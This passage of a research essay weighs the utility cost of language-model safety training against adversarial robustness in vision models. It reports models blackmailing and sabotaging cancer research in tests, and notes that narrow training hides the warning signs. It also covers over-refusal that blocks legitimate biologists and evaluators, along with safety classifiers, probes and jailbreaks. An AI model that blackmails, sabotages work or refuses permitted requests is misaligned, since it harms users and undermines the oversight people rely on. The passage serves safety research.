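These figures measure how well safety training works, not how much utility it removes. A developer who needs 3 million tokens instead of 85 million changes the model less, which should limit the damage to its utility, but confirming this would require comparing utility at equal safety. For now, it is **plausible** that better-matched data reduces the loss of utility, and the evidence is strongest for over-refusal.

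### Training early or late

ΔCLIP, which was trained on attacked images from the start, kept far more of its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets than CLIP models made robust afterwards. This advantage may not carry over to safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* tested something close to building in safety from the start, and its results are evidence against doing so.

Its starting point is that the pretraining data of language models contains a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction and research on AI systems that deceive people. Models may learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

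They tested the models on 4,174 questions that each offer one aligned and one misaligned action. On topics the synthetic documents covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%. On topics the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. The benefit remained after later chat training. When a prompt told the chat-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

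The researchers added the documents at three stages to find out whether timing matters. The table gives scores after chat training. The average covers seven tests, including MMLU, ARC Easy and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

| When the documents were added | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 85% | 66% | 49% |
| Throughout | 51% | 74% | 55% | 45% |
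| During the last tenth of training | 47% | 83% | 58% | 47% |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 47% | 83% | 63% | 47% |

Adding the documents throughout training lowered scores by about four points on average, and adding them only in a late extra stage lowered scores by about two. The safety benefit was nearly the same. After chat training, the model that saw the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the extra stage. The extra stage used about a tenth as much synthetic text. It also let developers start from a finished model instead of repeating a full training run, which took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

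A difference of two points is weak evidence that early training lowers scores more than late training. The researchers had the budget for only one run of each kind, and adding the documents also changed the order in which the model saw its other training text. The effects also varied by benchmark, which the averages don't show. Adding documents throughout lowered ARC Easy and PIQA by 11 points each and MMLU by two, while the late versions lost six points on MMLU and only two on ARC Easy.

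The contrast with ΔCLIP may come more from the variety of the data than from timing. Developers made the CLIP models robust after their original training, using only ImageNet photographs, while half the text in the late alignment stage was ordinary training text, which probably helped the model keep its other abilities. The methods also differ in what they change. A network must rebuild its visual features to resist pixel attacks, whereas a language model that has already learned how a well-behaved AI would act may need only to adopt that behavior.

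So "early is cheaper" is unsupported as a general rule. Early training may still be worthwhile for other reasons, and the models tested here are far smaller than those in everyday use. In the test questions, the model also only has to choose between two described actions, which is easier than behaving well over a long task.

### Good results on familiar tests

Training on one-step FGSM attacks made Mądry's networks look robust but gave them no protection against PGD.

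Kutasov and colleagues found a milder version of this in Claude. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misaligned behaviour on the test, but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

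They consider this kind of training risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem. For a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, they still think training directly on the fault is sensible.

The original failure also came from a gap in what the training covered. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training was chat, without tools that let the model act. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for conversation, but not for models that could send emails or run programs. Adding tool descriptions to the same harmful requests substantially reduced misaligned behaviour, even though the tools were no use for those requests.

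Kutasov and colleagues also found training data whose effects did carry over to other situations. The model trained on advice to users scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

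The claim that training against one test may not generalize is therefore **supported**, and this affects the total cost of safety. If every new threat needs its own training, the losses can add up, as they did when *Generalist++* lost standard accuracy after also being trained against ℓ2 attacks. Training that teaches general principles might avoid some of these losses. Nobody has found an equally general kind of training for image classifiers, so the precedent may be too pessimistic on this point.

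### Moving the cost into a separate component

On CIFAR-10, combining an accurate network with a robust one recovered standard accuracy but required extra computation. Developers of language models can do something similar by leaving the main model unchanged and adding a smaller model to flag harmful conversations.

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed, for instance that Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version on 5,000 real conversations with Claude. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

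*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) then reduced these costs in three steps. The earlier system had checked prompts and answers separately. The first step replaced those checks with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. This needed more computation, so the second step put a smaller classifier in front to pass on only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total. In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations that Claude produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

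The table shows how much computation each system adds, with the earlier system set at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Added computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
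| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 2025 paper's figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. However, when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the earlier system, it refused 0.073% of requests, and the new system improves on that by only about a third. The fall in computation is much larger and clearer. The final system's robustness is less certain, because its vulnerability rate is based on only one vulnerability and could easily have come out twice as high.

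These classifiers also limit how large the inherent cost can be. Let U be the share of harmless requests that a model answers well, and let r be the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. The classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so every request it lets through gets the same answer as before:

$$U_{\text{with classifier}}\;\ge\;U_{\text{without}}-r$$

With r at about 0.05%, utility falls by at most about 0.05 percentage points on average traffic. Any inherent loss at this level of protection can't be larger than that, because it would have to affect every possible system, including this one. The lesson that extra computation or a separate component can avoid some of the loss in utility is **supported** for the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. A filter like this can't replace training for qualities such as honesty, which the model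 needs in everything it does.

The average also doesn't show which users are affected most. A biologist asks many more questions that resemble dangerous ones than most users do, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did. The same problem arose on a larger scale with Claude Fable 5. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that this affected legitimate users and says it accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

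Anthropic later reduced these interventions by 85% for medical and biology questions, and by roughly 60% per session for some users' cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. A developer can therefore lose customers because of a safeguard even if it leaves the model's abilities intact.

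### Refusals that follow from policy

An image classifier loses standard accuracy when it gives up non-robust features that help it recognize ordinary images. A chat model can refuse a harmless request for a different reason, which is that someone who intends harm could send the same request. For example, two people may ask the same question about a virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other to cause an outbreak.

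Suppose a share q of the people who send a certain request want to do harm. Answering an honest person brings a benefit b, and answering a malicious one causes harm h. A system that sees only the request has to treat everyone who sends it alike, so it should answer only if

$$(1-q)\,b>q\,h$$

If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, and answering that sender does 100 times as much harm as answering an honest one does good, the system should answer. If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, it should refuse, and 999 honest people go without an answer. More training data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell honest senders from malicious ones. Given those values, this loss is inherent in the same sense as the loss in Dobriban and colleagues' overlapping Gaussian clouds.

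However, the size of this loss depends on how the developer weighs harm against benefit, which is a policy choice. Refusals can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because the developer has decided to accept more risk, and only the first shows that some of the earlier loss was unnecessary. Developers can also reduce this loss by finding out more about their users. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5 and offers the public Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards.

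### Forgetting, context and the measurement of ability

Most CIFAR-10 networks begin adversarial training with random weights, so they have no earlier abilities to lose. Safety training usually starts with a language model that has already been trained, and any further training on a narrow set of examples can make it forget other things. In a control experiment by Xhonneux and colleagues, further training lowered Phi-3-mini's MMLU score even without any attack. Lin and colleagues' success with model merging fits this explanation, since merging partly restores the original weights. A loss from forgetting is not inherent to safety training, because refusing dangerous requests does not require a model to become worse at translation.

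Vision research offers some precedent for pretrained models losing abilities during further training. Certain CLIP models lost much of their accuracy on other datasets after brief training on ImageNet. The usual CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't measure this loss because both networks are trained from scratch.

A language model can also behave differently depending on the role it is playing. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model had learned good behaviour mainly as part of the character Claude, and otherwise relied on pretraining text about AI. The R2D2 model's refusals similarly disappeared when researchers tested it without the chat template. Utility and safety both have to be measured in the setting where people will use the model, because a figure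 from one setting may be wrong for another.

Jailbreaking a chat model can make its answers worse, a drawback for attackers that has no counterpart in image classification. The attacker usually wants a competent answer, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to produce a wrong label. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using the methods of two jailbreaks to disguise the questions and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may therefore give the attacker little help, which a simple success rate doesn't measure.

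Finally, no single number corresponds to standard accuracy. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* lost different abilities depending on when they saw the added documents, so their ranking depends on which tests one includes. Safeguards outside the model also make ability harder to measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or Anthropic's system passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Whether this counts as a loss of ability depends on whether one is evaluating Fable 5 itself or the service its users receive.
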